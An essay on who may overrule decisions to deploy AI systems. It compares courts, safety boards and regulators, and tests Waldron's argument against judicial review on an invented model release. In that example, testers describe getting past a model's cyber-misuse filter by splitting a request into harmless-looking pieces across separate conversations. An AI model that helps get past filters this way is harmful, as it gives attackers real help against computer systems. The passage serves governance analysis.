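# When an independent body may overrule a decision to deploy an AI system

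## What it means to overrule a decision to deploy an AI system

A deployment decision is the decision to make an AI system available to the public, to selected customers or to people inside the company that built it. The company normally chooses what to release and when, although laws may require it to run tests and publish reports first, and an official may sometimes order it to hold a system back.

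Overruling a decision to deploy an AI system means that somebody else cancels or replaces it. A regulator can do this where the law gives it the power. The harder case is a body independent of both the company and the regulator, which might step in even when those two agree. The two main candidates are courts and safety boards. Through judicial review, courts examine whether a statute, rule or official order is lawful, and can set it aside or declare it unlawful. Safety boards are standing groups, separate from a company's management, that review the safety of AI releases. Their powers range from giving advice to vetoing a release.

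### From test results to release

Suppose a company wants to sell a model it has trained. Its own staff first test the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the maker of ChatGPT does this. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level. The tests only approximate what an attacker would do in the world. Some can help rule a danger out, but none can establish on its own that the danger exists. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better techniques may later draw out more. The company must therefore make a judgement based on all the evidence, and informed people can disagree about it.

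The results then go to management. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its process in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. In-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. OpenAI's process is similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

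Anthropic's board of directors mostly becomes involved after the two executives have decided. The executives send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' systems already pose much of the risk. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, so its disapproval could matter a good deal later. He also found that the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The scaling policy names two people, but it is voluntary, and the board can amend it after consulting the trust.

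Outside reviewers already have a role in this process, but they cannot stop a release. When Anthropic commissions an external review, the reviewers receive a nearly complete Risk Report within a week of when the board does. They have 30 days to comment publicly, including to disagree, but Anthropic does not delay the release for their comments.

The regulator comes last, if there is one with a decision to make. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for companies to document how they assess severe risks and to report on the models covered. A duty to report does not by itself give anyone the power to refuse a release. In the United States, a general power to do so was still a proposal in September 2026, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft under negotiation.

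An independent body could intervene before management decides, with access to the test results; between management's approval and the launch; after the regulator has acted or declined to act; or after the launch, when it can only have the system withdrawn. A body that intervenes later has more evidence but can prevent less harm.

### Vetoes, suspensive and final

An override cancels or replaces another body's decision. A veto is narrower because it can stop a decision from taking effect but cannot replace it. A safety board with a veto can keep a model off the market, but it cannot order the company to ship an older model instead or design the safeguards itself. The board can still say what would change its decision, and a company in a hurry will listen, so the board can easily end up using its veto to negotiate the terms of release.

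A suspensive veto delays a decision for a limited time, or until another body confirms or lifts the veto. A final veto cannot be lifted by any other body through ordinary procedure. Britain's House of Lords has held both kinds. According to the Institute for Government, the Parliament Act of 1911 reduced the Lords' veto to a power to delay bills by up to two parliamentary sessions, and a second act in 1949 cut the delay to one year for most bills. The French constitution of 1791 let Louis XVI delay decrees for much longer. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Suspensive Veto* records that a decree he refused became law only once the next two legislatures had also passed it. His use of the power helped bring down the monarchy in August 1792.

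So the effect of a "suspensive" veto depends on how long the delay lasts and what it holds up. A bill is usually still worth passing after a year's delay, but an AI model delayed that long may come out after its own successors, which for the company is close to a final veto.

The classic argument for preferring the weaker power comes from Alexander Hamilton, who defended the proposed US Constitution in 1788. It lets the president return a bill to Congress, and the bill then becomes law only if two thirds of each house pass it again. In *The Federalist 73*, Hamilton argued that an official would use this "qualified negative" more readily than an absolute one, because someone afraid to block a law alone might still send it back if others would share the responsibility. He noted that the British Crown had not used its absolute veto for a very long time, while a council in New York had used its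 qualified veto freely and often with success. Two cases do not prove a rule, but the same worry applies to AI companies, where a safety board that can only stay silent or cancel a product may well stay silent. Hamilton also expected that people would hold back from rash actions if they foresaw a veto. If he was right, the number of vetoes understates the power's effect.

Hamilton also addressed the objection that a power to stop bad laws can stop good ones. A reviewer of AI systems can likewise go wrong in two ways, by letting a dangerous system through (a missed danger) or by stopping a safe one (a false block). Hamilton considered the loss of a few good laws a minor harm because he believed that his country made too many laws and that keeping things as they were usually did more good than harm. Anyone who applies his answer to AI has to defend the same belief about AI releases, which many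 developers would reject.

A power to block a release also differs from a power to permit one, although either can keep a system off the market. If the reviewing body can only block, the release goes ahead unless the body acts, and its approval amounts to a promise not to use the veto. If the law requires the body's permission, the company has to wait for it, so a slow or understaffed office can hold up a product without ever deciding that anything is wrong with it. The burden of proof usually differs too, because a company that needs permission has to show that its system is safe enough, whereas a body that wants to block a release has to find grounds for doing so and can concentrate on the few releases that worry it.

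Medicine regulation is a familiar example of a power to permit. No international authority has this power over AI, but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants one, according to Libnanews' *AI*, a summary of his November 2026 remarks. Companies would submit evidence on a model's benefits and possible harms to this authority before selling the model.

### Three things a body can review

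People who argue about overruling decisions about AI often fail to distinguish three things a body might review. The first is a general rule, such as California's statute, which applies to every company that meets its conditions. The second is an official's order about one system. For example, US export-control restrictions took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says the halt began on 12 June and the restrictions were lifted on 30 June. The third is the company's own choice to release or withhold a system.

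An override can either allow or block deployment, depending on which kind of decision is under review. A court that sets aside an order against a model puts the model back on the market, while a safety board that vetoes a launch keeps the model off the market. A court that strikes down a general rule may do neither immediately, but still change what every developer has to do next year.

Courts and safety boards also normally review different things. Judicial review covers rules and orders. A private company's launch is neither, so a court needs some further legal basis to act on it. A safety board reviews the launch itself but has no authority over statutes. Legislators can change this division. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among US lawmakers in the autumn of 2026, a federal judge would decide whether a particular release should stop, which is the kind of question safety boards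 exist to answer.

### Five questions to ask of any veto

Two bodies can both "have a veto" and have little else in common. Five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. What triggers it? The body may review every release, or only those above some level of danger, or only those that someone complains about. A veto that nobody can set in motion is worth nothing.
2. What evidence does the body see? It may receive the company's summary, the full test results, or access to the model for tests of its own. It also matters whether the company's internal dissenters can reach it.
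3. What standard does it apply? The standard of review is how wrong a decision must be before the reviewing body may overturn it. The body may be free to substitute its own judgement, or it may have to find that no sensible decision-maker could have gone ahead.
4. What does its decision do? It may delay a launch, cancel it, or withdraw a system already in use, for one group of users or for all of them.
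5. Who can reverse it, and how quickly? The answer separates suspensive vetoes from final ones.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge stop the release of an AI model outright, but the standard is so demanding that the judge would seldom have occasion to. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the process would start with a finding by an independent evaluator, who must alert the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department would then put the evidence before a federal judge in Washington. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to be imminent, involve more than 50 people killed or injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The judge could suspend the release, and a higher court could ordinarily hear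 an appeal.

### A running example: Northmere and Tern

An invented case will help to compare the arguments. A developer called Northmere wants to release a model called Tern. The facts are these.

- Northmere plans to open Tern to the public in ten days. It will keep the model on its own servers, so it can withdraw Tern at any time, but it cannot take back what users have already learned or built with it.
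- Tern is good at finding flaws in software. A filter blocks requests for help with breaking into computer systems. Northmere's testers know a way around it: they split a request into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over separate conversations. This worked in 12 of 40 attempts.
- Northmere ran a trial with 20 volunteers who had basic computing skills and two days to break into a practice network. Of the ten who had only public tools, three succeeded. Of the ten who also had Tern and the way around the filter, five succeeded.
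- Six evaluators studied the results. Four concluded that Tern gives attackers about as much help as they could find in public. Two concluded that it may give them serious help, and that Northmere should hold it back because nobody can rule this out.
- The chief executive sided with the four and approved the release, with extra monitoring for the known trick. The board has read the dissent and raised no objection.
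- The regulator has the whole file, including the dissent. It has the legal power to suspend a release that poses a serious risk, and has told Northmere in writing that it will not use it.
- A stronger filter would take six weeks to build. Hospitals and software firms want Tern now, to find and mend flaws in their own systems.
- Nobody has hidden evidence or acted in bad faith, and nobody claims that Northmere has broken the law.

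The evaluators disagree over how to classify Tern, using a distinction that real companies also draw. In its tiers for cyber risk, OpenAI separates help "equivalent to publicly available resources" from "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. Northmere's trial does not show which category Tern belongs in. If Tern made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in its favour about one time in three. The four evaluators therefore do not read much into the gap. The other two reply that such a small trial could easily have produced the same figures if Tern seriously helped attackers. Both points are correct, and arguing further about the same 20 volunteers will not settle the dispute. This is reasonable disagreement, the kind that persists among informed people who argue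 in good faith.

The case includes all three objects of review: the law that gives the regulator its power, the regulator's written decision to leave Tern alone, and Northmere's choice to launch. A court reviewing the regulator's decision would ask whether it was lawful. A safety board would have to decide whether Tern should wait six weeks for the better filter, and its decision would depend largely on its standard of review. The board could stop the launch if it were allowed to stop any release it would not have approved itself, but it would struggle if it first had to find Northmere's decision unreasonable, because four of the six evaluators sided with the company.

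## Waldron's argument from reasonable disagreement

When people reasonably disagree, somebody still has to decide. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about who that should be, mostly in debates about judicial review. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made one of the most discussed arguments against letting judges strike down laws. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he considers a working democracy whose members take rights seriously but disagree about what those rights are. He argues that their legislature should settle the matter and that judges should not be able to overrule its decision. Murray (2019), in *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory*, ranks Waldron among the most influential figures in the constitutional debate but accuses him of neglecting moral philosophy.

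### What Waldron attacks and what he assumes

Waldron attacks strong-form review, in which a court can refuse to apply a statute because it violates somebody's rights, and the legislature cannot restore the law by an ordinary vote. The United States has this system. He objects much less to weak-form review, in which the legislature keeps the last word. He counts Canada as strong-form because its legislatures rarely use their power to pass a law "notwithstanding" the country's charter of rights.

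Waldron does not challenge the courts' power over the executive. Almost everyone accepts that officials may do only what the law authorises and that courts may enforce this, and he assumes that courts already do. Some colleagues asked whether his argument would also protect officials who act under very old statutes, or under statutes that courts have to interpret heavily. He concedes that this needs more discussion, and that extending the argument this way might look like either an attractive application of it or a reduction of it to absurdity. He also sets aside unelected bodies that examine bills before they become law, as a senate might. He does not call this judicial review, though he thinks the case against it may be similar.

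The argument applies to a society that meets four assumptions. First, its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order: all adults can vote, elections are fair and regular, and a large legislature debates bills in several stages. Second, its courts are also in good order: they are independent, mostly unelected, and decide the cases that litigants bring to them. Third, most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights, and may well have put them in a bill of rights. Fourth, they disagree substantially, persistently and in good faith about what those rights require. Waldron says that if any of these assumptions fails, the argument may fail too. He does not assume that the legislature mostly passes just laws.

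Waldron has in mind disputes over issues such as abortion, affirmative action, racist speech and limits on campaign spending. He thinks that, contrary to a common assumption, people who share a commitment to a right can disagree about its central cases as well as its marginal ones. Two people can both regard free speech as fundamental, for example, and still disagree about whether the law may ban racist speech, which both consider a central case. A bill of rights is relevant to such a dispute but does not resolve it, because its drafters chose wording vague enough for both sides to accept.

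### What makes a disagreement reasonable

Waldron bases his account of reasonable disagreement on what the political philosopher John Rawls called the "burdens of judgment". Rawls held that people make many of their most important judgements under conditions in which even conscientious, fully rational people will not all reach the same conclusion, even after free discussion. The difficulty of the question is enough to explain why they differ, so nobody has to infer that the other side is ignorant, perverse or self-interested, although some people on any side will be. Rawls applied this mainly to disagreements about what makes a good life and hesitated to extend it to justice, but Waldron applies it to both justice and rights.

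Waldron allows that there may be a correct answer about, say, abortion, so he is not a relativist. But people can reasonably disagree about what that answer is, so a society cannot settle the dispute by appealing to it. He concludes that whether moral claims are objectively true makes no difference to who should decide. Murray disagrees, arguing that the case for giving the decision to whoever is most likely to decide correctly about rights assumes that there are correct answers. A philosopher who denied this could dismiss the case outright, but Waldron does not deny it, so he has to answer the case on its merits.

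Waldron's argument depends on the disagreement being reasonable. In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, a review of Waldron's earlier book on the subject, Estlund (2000) pointed out that the bare fact that people disagree, which he calls brute disagreement, proves very little. One citizen may reject a proposal because it would give too much power to the fairies, and another because it would not make him king, but neither objection should count against the proposal. Anybody can observe that people disagree about everything, but the claim that they disagree *reasonably* about everything is partly a moral one, so it needs a defense. Waldron accepts the distinction. His argument therefore covers only disputes in which both sides have a respectable case, and people may well dispute which those are.

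### From disagreement to a procedure

The law has to permit or restrict abortion even when people disagree about it. Waldron argues that a rule upholding the legislature's decision unless it violates rights would not settle such a dispute, because people disagree about whether the decision violates rights. They need a procedure that will settle the dispute without restarting it, a point Waldron traces to Thomas Hobbes. The reasons for choosing the procedure must also be ones that both sides could accept. For example, opponents of abortion could not accept courts on the grounds that courts will protect it.

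Any procedure will sometimes give the wrong answer. A citizen may then have to say that a law was a mistake but should stand because the majority chose it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim regarded this as a paradox of democracy. Waldron replies that it arises for anyone who has views about both what should be done and who should decide. People who defend a court's authority, for example, must sometimes defend rulings they think are wrong.

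An obvious difficulty is that people also disagree about procedures. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that if every disagreement calls for a procedure to resolve it, then a disagreement about procedures calls for a further procedure, and so on without end. Waldron answers that a society has to adopt some procedure anyway, so it must weigh the reasons for and against each candidate, even if people disagree about those reasons too. He adds that Christiano never showed that the regress does any harm.

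This explains why people must go on to discuss procedures, but not why the losers in that discussion should accept the result. Kaufman and Runnels (2016) object in *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review* that the argument from disagreement "proves too much". If disagreement about rights deprives a constitutional list of rights of its authority, then disagreement about majority rule should do the same to majority rule.

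Estlund had already put the problem more exactly. He found three claims in Waldron's book that cannot all be true:

- Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis that nobody can reasonably reject.
- People can reasonably reject any view about what justice, fairness or legitimacy requires.
- A fair majority vote, taken after proper debate, makes a law binding.

The first two claims together imply that no government has any authority, which contradicts the third. Estlund would give up the second. He thinks anyone who believes in legitimate government must accept that some objections to its basic procedure are unreasonable, even when the people raising them are neither mad nor wicked.

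According to Estlund, Waldron tried a different response at a conference in 1999. He suggested that a law must be justifiable to each person before that person has a duty to obey it, but that the state may enforce the law either way. Estlund replied that the state could then have enforced the best laws from the start, without ever needing a majority vote. That objection is hard to answer. The 2006 essay is more successful because it makes a weaker claim. It treats legitimacy as partly comparative, so majority rule has to be fairer than the available alternatives but not beyond objection. However, the result of that comparison can change when the alternatives change.

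### Whether courts decide better

Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reasons for preferring one procedure to another. Outcome reasons favour giving the decision to whoever is likely to decide well, while process reasons favour giving it to certain people whatever they are likely to decide. For example, a parent has the right to decide whether to punish her child on a bus, even if another passenger would judge the matter better.

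In a 2003 reply to Waldron about participation and judicial review, Aileen Kavanagh argued that people who disagree about what rights there are can still use outcome reasons, because they do not need a precise account of rights to judge which institution protects rights best. They can compare how legislators and judges reach decisions, what influences each group, and how individuals can bring their claims to each. Waldron agrees that outcome reasons deserve serious attention. He says that if one institution were clearly better at working out what rights people have, this would weigh very heavily in its favour. He therefore cannot rely on the right to participate alone. He also has to show that courts have no clear advantage, and he examines three advantages that their defenders claim.

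The first supposed advantage of courts is that judges see how a law affects a particular person, which Waldron calls mostly a myth. By the time a case reaches a high court, little about the individual remains in it, and campaigning groups have often picked the plaintiff to illustrate a general argument. Legislatures hear about individuals too, through hearings and lobbying. For example, New Jersey passed Megan's Law, which set up a register of sex offenders, after a sex offender murdered a seven-year-old girl. Waldron thinks legislatures are also better placed to consider what a single case means for the millions of other people a law will affect.

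Waldron also thinks that working from the text of a bill of rights distracts courts from the moral question, because judges argue instead about the words and how to interpret old ones. What the text omits can mislead them too. If it protects property but doesn't mention welfare, judges may give property too much weight and strike down laws meant to help the poor. American courts struck down some 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

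The last claim is that judges give reasons. Waldron replies that legislators do too, and that their reasons are often better. He compares the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, which established a right to abortion in 1973, with a debate on abortion in the British House of Commons in 1966. He finds only a couple of paragraphs on the moral importance of reproductive rights in the Court's opinion of about fifty pages. The Commons debate fills about a hundred pages, most of them about the questions that divide people: the status of the fetus, the situation of pregnant women, and what the law should do about private morality. Members who opposed the bill praised the House for how it had listened to them.

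One excellent debate shows that a legislature can reason well about rights, but not how often it does. As Waldron mentions, the parties had also released their members to vote as they wished. He admits that legislatures sometimes act in panic or parrot slogans, but answers that these are failures by a legislature's own standards, whereas a court that dwells on texts and precedents is doing what courts are supposed to do. That is a fair point about the design of the two institutions, but it does not show which of them makes more mistakes. Waldron claims only that the outcome reasons are inconclusive.

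Kaufman and Runnels object that Waldron has misdescribed his opponents. In their view, the main defenders of judicial review, above all the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, do not argue from good consequences. But they quote a passage in which Dworkin says he sees no alternative to a "result-driven" standard for choosing institutions. They explain that he meant choosing the institution most likely to give the best answers about what democracy requires, rather than the one that produces the best results in particular cases. Even on their reading, this is an outcome reason in Waldron's sense. The legal scholar Richard Fallon offers a different reply to Waldron, arguing that an additional veto can prevent violations of rights even if judges are no wiser than legislators.

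### Why an equal say favours the legislature

If the outcome reasons are inconclusive, the process reasons are decisive. Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost an argument about her rights and still thinks, not unreasonably, that she was correct. She asks why these particular people should be the ones to decide, and why the views of those among them who agreed with her did not count for more.

A legislature has good answers to both questions. About five hundred people decide for a quarter of a billion because the citizen had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them. The legislators then decide by majority because, Waldron argues, doing so favours neither side in advance, treats the participants as equals, and gives each opinion the most weight it can have while all opinions count equally. Voting at both stages roughly reproduces what would happen if all the citizens voted on the issue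 themselves. Real elections and legislatures fall short of this, but Waldron asks only for reasonable fairness.

The same questions are harder to answer for the US Supreme Court. Its nine judges decide because an elected president nominated them and an elected Senate confirmed them. This gives them some democratic standing, but much less than legislators, who must stand for re-election. The judges also decide by majority, so five can outvote four. Citizens and their representatives can defend majority voting by arguing that each voter has a claim to equal treatment, but Waldron sees no such claim among judges, who represent nobody. One could instead defend majority voting among judges with a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which implies that a majority of judges is more likely to be right than a single judge if each is right more often than not. But that is an outcome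 reason, and the same theorem implies that a legislature of several hundred would be even more likely to be right.

Dworkin valued participation partly because it assures people that others regard them as equals and helps them accept decisions as their own. Waldron thinks this sounds like a headmaster explaining the benefits of a school council. He says that people shut out of a decision that binds them are wronged, whether or not including them would have had good effects.

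Kaufman and Runnels doubt that the legislature is so much more democratic than the court. James Madison, who co-wrote *The Federalist* with Hamilton, wanted representatives to use their own judgement rather than repeat their constituents' views, so the legislature only approximates self-government. This weakens Waldron's comparison, but he could accept it and still hold that the legislature is more democratic than the court. He never claims that legislatures are perfect, and voters can remove a representative whose judgement they dislike.

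Estlund raises a deeper objection, which is that a coin toss is also perfectly fair, since it favours nobody, yet no one thinks a country should make its laws that way. Waldron had considered a similar method, a lottery that picks one person's view at random, and had answered that majority rule gives each person a greater chance of determining the result. Estlund confirms this. With 101 voters, a given voter has about an 8 per cent chance of breaking a tie if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, but only about a 1 per cent chance of winning the lottery.

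Estlund objects that fairness does not explain why this chance matters. If the aim were a high and equal chance of being decisive, tiny legislatures would be best, because the same calculation gives each member of a chamber of five a chance of about 38 per cent. Yet Waldron wants large and varied assemblies that debate before they vote. Estlund thinks the natural reason to want them is that they are more likely to decide wisely.

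Waldron can reply that he is defending each person's right to have a say, which is more than a right to fair treatment, and that a coin toss gives nobody a say. This explains why people should vote, but he needs reasons based on outcomes to explain why they should debate first or why the assembly should be large. Needing such reasons does not imply that judges should decide. Estlund himself expects that people could reasonably doubt the superior wisdom of any proposed elite, and he thinks that large deliberating assemblies may be less open to such doubts.

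Waldron also limits what majorities may decide. He agrees with Dworkin that if one passenger must be thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat, the people aboard should not vote on which one. They may vote on a general rule, such as whether to draw lots. His defence of majority voting therefore applies to making rules and does not automatically extend to decisions about named individuals.

### Majority tyranny and the cases where the argument lapses

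Waldron argues that losing a vote is not the same as suffering tyranny. This is his reply to the many people who support strong courts because they fear that a majority will oppress everyone else. He distinguishes the people who are outvoted (the decisional minority) from the people whose rights are at stake (the topical minority). A man who votes for abortion rights and loses belongs only to the first group. Tyranny of the majority becomes a serious danger when the two groups coincide, as when white legislators vote for white privilege over the opposition of black legislators. The groups do not coincide on abortion and affirmative action, because men and women, and black and white Americans, stand on both sides. Courts can also act tyrannically, and Waldron thinks a majority's tyrannical decision at least has the merit that nobody was excluded from making it.

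Dworkin rejected the idea of democracy behind this reply, and Kaufman and Runnels develop his view. They see democracy as a joint undertaking in which citizens govern themselves as equals, which requires the state to treat everyone's interests with equal concern. A majority that votes to enslave a minority is not exercising self-government. On this view, constitutional rights make democratic decisions possible, and a court that enforces them correctly does not diminish democracy.

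Waldron answers that it still matters who decides what democracy requires. If only men could vote on the question, women would have a complaint even if the men reached the right answer. He then distinguishes two meanings of the claim that majority rule is legitimate only among people who respect one another's rights. If respecting rights means holding the correct view of them, no society has ever qualified. If it means taking rights seriously and trying in good faith to work out what they are, the society he describes already qualifies. Kaufman and Runnels write that his essay virtually ignores this line of argument, which is unfair because he discusses it for three pages.

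Their better objection is that a right cannot restrain the majority if the majority decides what the right means. Waldron answers that somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it, whether a supreme court or a parliament, will be judging the acceptability of their own views. So handing the decision to judges does not remove the problem, but people may still have good reason to fear an unchecked majority more than an unchecked court. How much reason they have depends on the society, and above all on whether most of its members care about the rights of others.

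Kaufman and Runnels call that assumption highly implausible. They cite the mass killings in Bosnia, Rwanda and Darfur, and the eleven southern US states that took the vote from almost all their black citizens in the 1890s. None of these places meets Waldron's conditions, so they don't refute his argument, which applies only where those conditions hold. The southern states are the more troubling example. They had elections, legislatures and a national bill of rights, and the people who ran them could have believed they were working democracies, so a society may not be a good judge of whether it meets the conditions.

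Waldron accepts that his argument does not hold in what he calls non-core cases, where one of its assumptions fails. The legislature may be badly unrepresentative, or the majority may be prejudiced against what the US Supreme Court in 1938 called "discrete and insular minorities". Waldron takes "insular" to describe a group that shares too few interests with others to find allies. He says that losing often does not entitle a group to special protection, and gives the example of American Bolsheviks, who lose every vote.

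Even then, Waldron says, the case for courts still has to be made. If judges share the majority's prejudice, review will achieve nothing. They can help if the elite sympathize with the minority more than ordinary people do, because judges can act on that sympathy without fearing the voters. If ordinary people are more sympathetic than the elite, an elected legislature is more likely to help. Waldron also asks how judicial review affects the legislature over time. He has heard it suggested that American state legislatures take rights less seriously because they know the courts will correct them, but he says he does not know how far this is true.

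## Whether that argument protects companies and regulators

Waldron wrote about legislatures, but a company that resents outside review could borrow his reasoning. It could argue that informed people disagree in good faith about whether Northmere should release Tern, that somebody has to decide, and that the chief executive has done so. A safety board that stops the launch, on this view, only replaces one disputable opinion with another. The regulator that declined to suspend Tern could make much the same argument. Whether the reasoning works for either of them depends on how closely they resemble a legislature.

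### A company has no electorate

Most of Waldron's assumptions hold at Northmere. The country has independent courts, the evaluators disagree honestly, and the staff may care about other people's safety as much as legislators care about rights. But the company lacks an electorate. Shareholders usually choose a company's directors, and they vote in proportion to the shares they hold. The people whom attackers could harm with Tern's help have no say unless they own shares. Suppose criminals use Tern to shut down a hospital, and a patient there asks, like the citizen in Waldron's essay, "Why them? Why not me?" A legislature could reply that she had the same vote as everyone else, but Northmere could not, so the process reasons do not protect its decision.

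Waldron also expects that people who take rights seriously will often disagree in ways that don't follow their own interests. But a company earns money from a launch and usually earns nothing from a delay. Its executives may set this aside, but the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Waldron quotes, argued that we can know self-interest distorts judgement without knowing the right answer, so we may prefer a decision-maker with nothing to gain. Raz added that people with nothing at stake may not try very hard to find out what is just, which is an equally good reason to hear from the company and from the patient.

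*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 per cent. They continue to develop AI, perhaps for respectable reasons such as a belief that more careless rivals would build the same systems anyway, but nobody elected them to accept that risk on everyone else's behalf.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Abiri accepts that its writers are serious people who worked hard on it, but he argues that a company can show the public exactly how it uses its power and still have no democratic mandate to use it. He proposes that the public should help draft such documents.

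Waldron argues that disputes should be settled within each society partly because outsiders should not dictate the answer. People in other countries can therefore also complain if Northmere opens Tern to the whole world on one day, since that settles the matter for them before their legislatures have discussed it. A regulator in Northmere's home country can't fully answer this complaint either, because these people did not vote for the legislators who gave the regulator its power.

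### Other reasons to leave the decision with the company

A company can argue from ownership instead. It built the model, and people may normally use and sell what they own without asking permission. Like Waldron's parent on the bus, it can claim a right to decide whether or not it decides best. But owning a model does not include a right to endanger strangers with it, just as a parent's authority does not extend to other passengers' children. Nearly everything people do puts others at some small risk, however, so anyone who wants to interfere with an owner still has to give a reason. Ownership protects a decision to withhold a model much better than a decision to release one, because withholding it normally creates no new danger. A safety board with only a veto respects this difference, since it cannot force a company to launch.

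The company's knowledge is a stronger ground. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Most of the people able to evaluate the leading systems work for the firms that build them. She sees this as a reason to pay for independent research institutes rather than to trust the firms. Her example of independent testing is METR, a nonprofit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. METR has shown that outsiders can do such work, but it depends on the companies for access and accepts computing credits from them.

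A company can also share what it knows. Northmere has already given its regulator the whole file, and it could give a safety board the same file and access to the model. Some knowledge is harder to hand over, such as a tester's sense of which results look odd, so a reviewer has good reason to question the testers in person. None of this requires the company to have the last word. The company's knowledge is also mostly about the model, and hospitals know more about how quickly they could repair the flaws that Tern finds.

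Legal liability gives a company a reason to be careful, so perhaps nobody needs to check its decisions in advance if victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. Suppose a company worth $5 billion believes that a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and a release that earns it $100 million looks worthwhile. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, up to the limit of the policy. Tracing is harder to fix, because a hospital may never learn which tool an intruder used. Even when the harm is traced and the company pays, compensation cannot help a patient who has died.

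Northmere can also act faster than an outside body. It can change its mind in an afternoon, while an outside body might take months to decide on a filter that takes six weeks to build. This is a good reason to give reviewers tight deadlines and to let Northmere withdraw Tern immediately, without anyone's consent. It is a weaker reason to allow a launch without review, because withdrawing Tern can't undo what users have already learned.

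Companies also point to their own restraint. Anthropic held back its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks, and some forecasters in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) think that such choices make state action less necessary. The median expert in that survey saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Hatheway objects that relying on company restraint makes the public's safety depend on who happens to be chief executive. A reviewer also can't infer much about one company from another's restraint.

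These grounds justify a presumption in the company's favour, giving reviewers access to its experts, and setting deadlines, but not making the company's decision final.

### What a regulator inherits from the legislature

A regulator can answer the patient better. She and her fellow citizens elected the legislators who passed the statute giving the regulator its power. The executive may also have an elected head. But Waldron's argument does not cover officials, and a court that stops an official from exceeding the powers granted by a statute is carrying out the legislature's decision.

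Cases are harder when the official has stayed within the statute and a reviewer simply disagrees. How much deference the official deserves, meaning how much weight the decision should get because of who made it, depends on how much the legislature decided itself. Suppose the law required Northmere's regulator to suspend any model that at least doubled beginners' success rate in a break-in trial with 200 volunteers or more. Legislators would have debated that threshold and voted for it, so a safety board that applied a stricter one would be overruling them. The law in the example provides only that the regulator may suspend a release that poses a serious risk. The regulator had to decide what counts as serious, so its choice has much less of the legislature's authority behind it.

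Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out tests for when a democracy should hand power to officials whom politicians cannot easily control (*Unelected Power*, lecture slides, 2023). The tests are that the public broadly agrees on the purpose, that politicians would struggle to keep to it themselves, and that the job involves no big choices about high-level values or about who gains and loses. After public debate, the legislature should also set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Decisions about AI releases do badly on these tests. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people differ over how much danger to accept in return for better medicine or software, and the people who gain may not be the people in danger. By Tucker's tests, an independent regulator could properly apply a limit that legislators had set, but should not choose the limit.

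Expertise does not change this because, as Tucker points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. He thinks the best reason to insulate officials from politics is that they can stick to a widely supported goal that politicians might abandon because they must compete for short-term popularity.

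A legislature might reply that it cannot write useful limits for a technology that changes every few months, and that it deliberately chose vague words. That choice also deserves respect, which is a reason for a board with no public mandate not to replace the regulator's view with its own. But if the same legislature created both bodies, neither has a stronger mandate, and the statute should specify which prevails.

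Clear standards also make a regulator easier to correct. In the first version of the example, if Tern had tripled the success rate in a large enough trial and the regulator still did nothing, anyone could see that the regulator had broken the law. A court would find that much harder to establish under the vaguer law.

Two other things reduce the deference a regulator can claim. An order about one company's model resembles the vote on which passenger should leave the lifeboat, which Waldron's defence of majority voting does not cover. A regulator may also have failed to act because it was short of staff, in which case there is no judgement to defer to. But Northmere's regulator read the file, including the dissent, and put its decision in writing, so its view of the facts, at least, deserves consideration.

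### Whether a safety board does any better

Waldron treats legitimacy as partly comparative, so the legitimacy of an unelected safety board depends largely on whose decision it overrules. His complaint that courts disenfranchise citizens does not apply when the board blocks a company's launch, because the public had no vote in the company's decision. The complaint applies in full when the board overrules a regulator that is applying a clear statute, unless the legislature gave the board that power.

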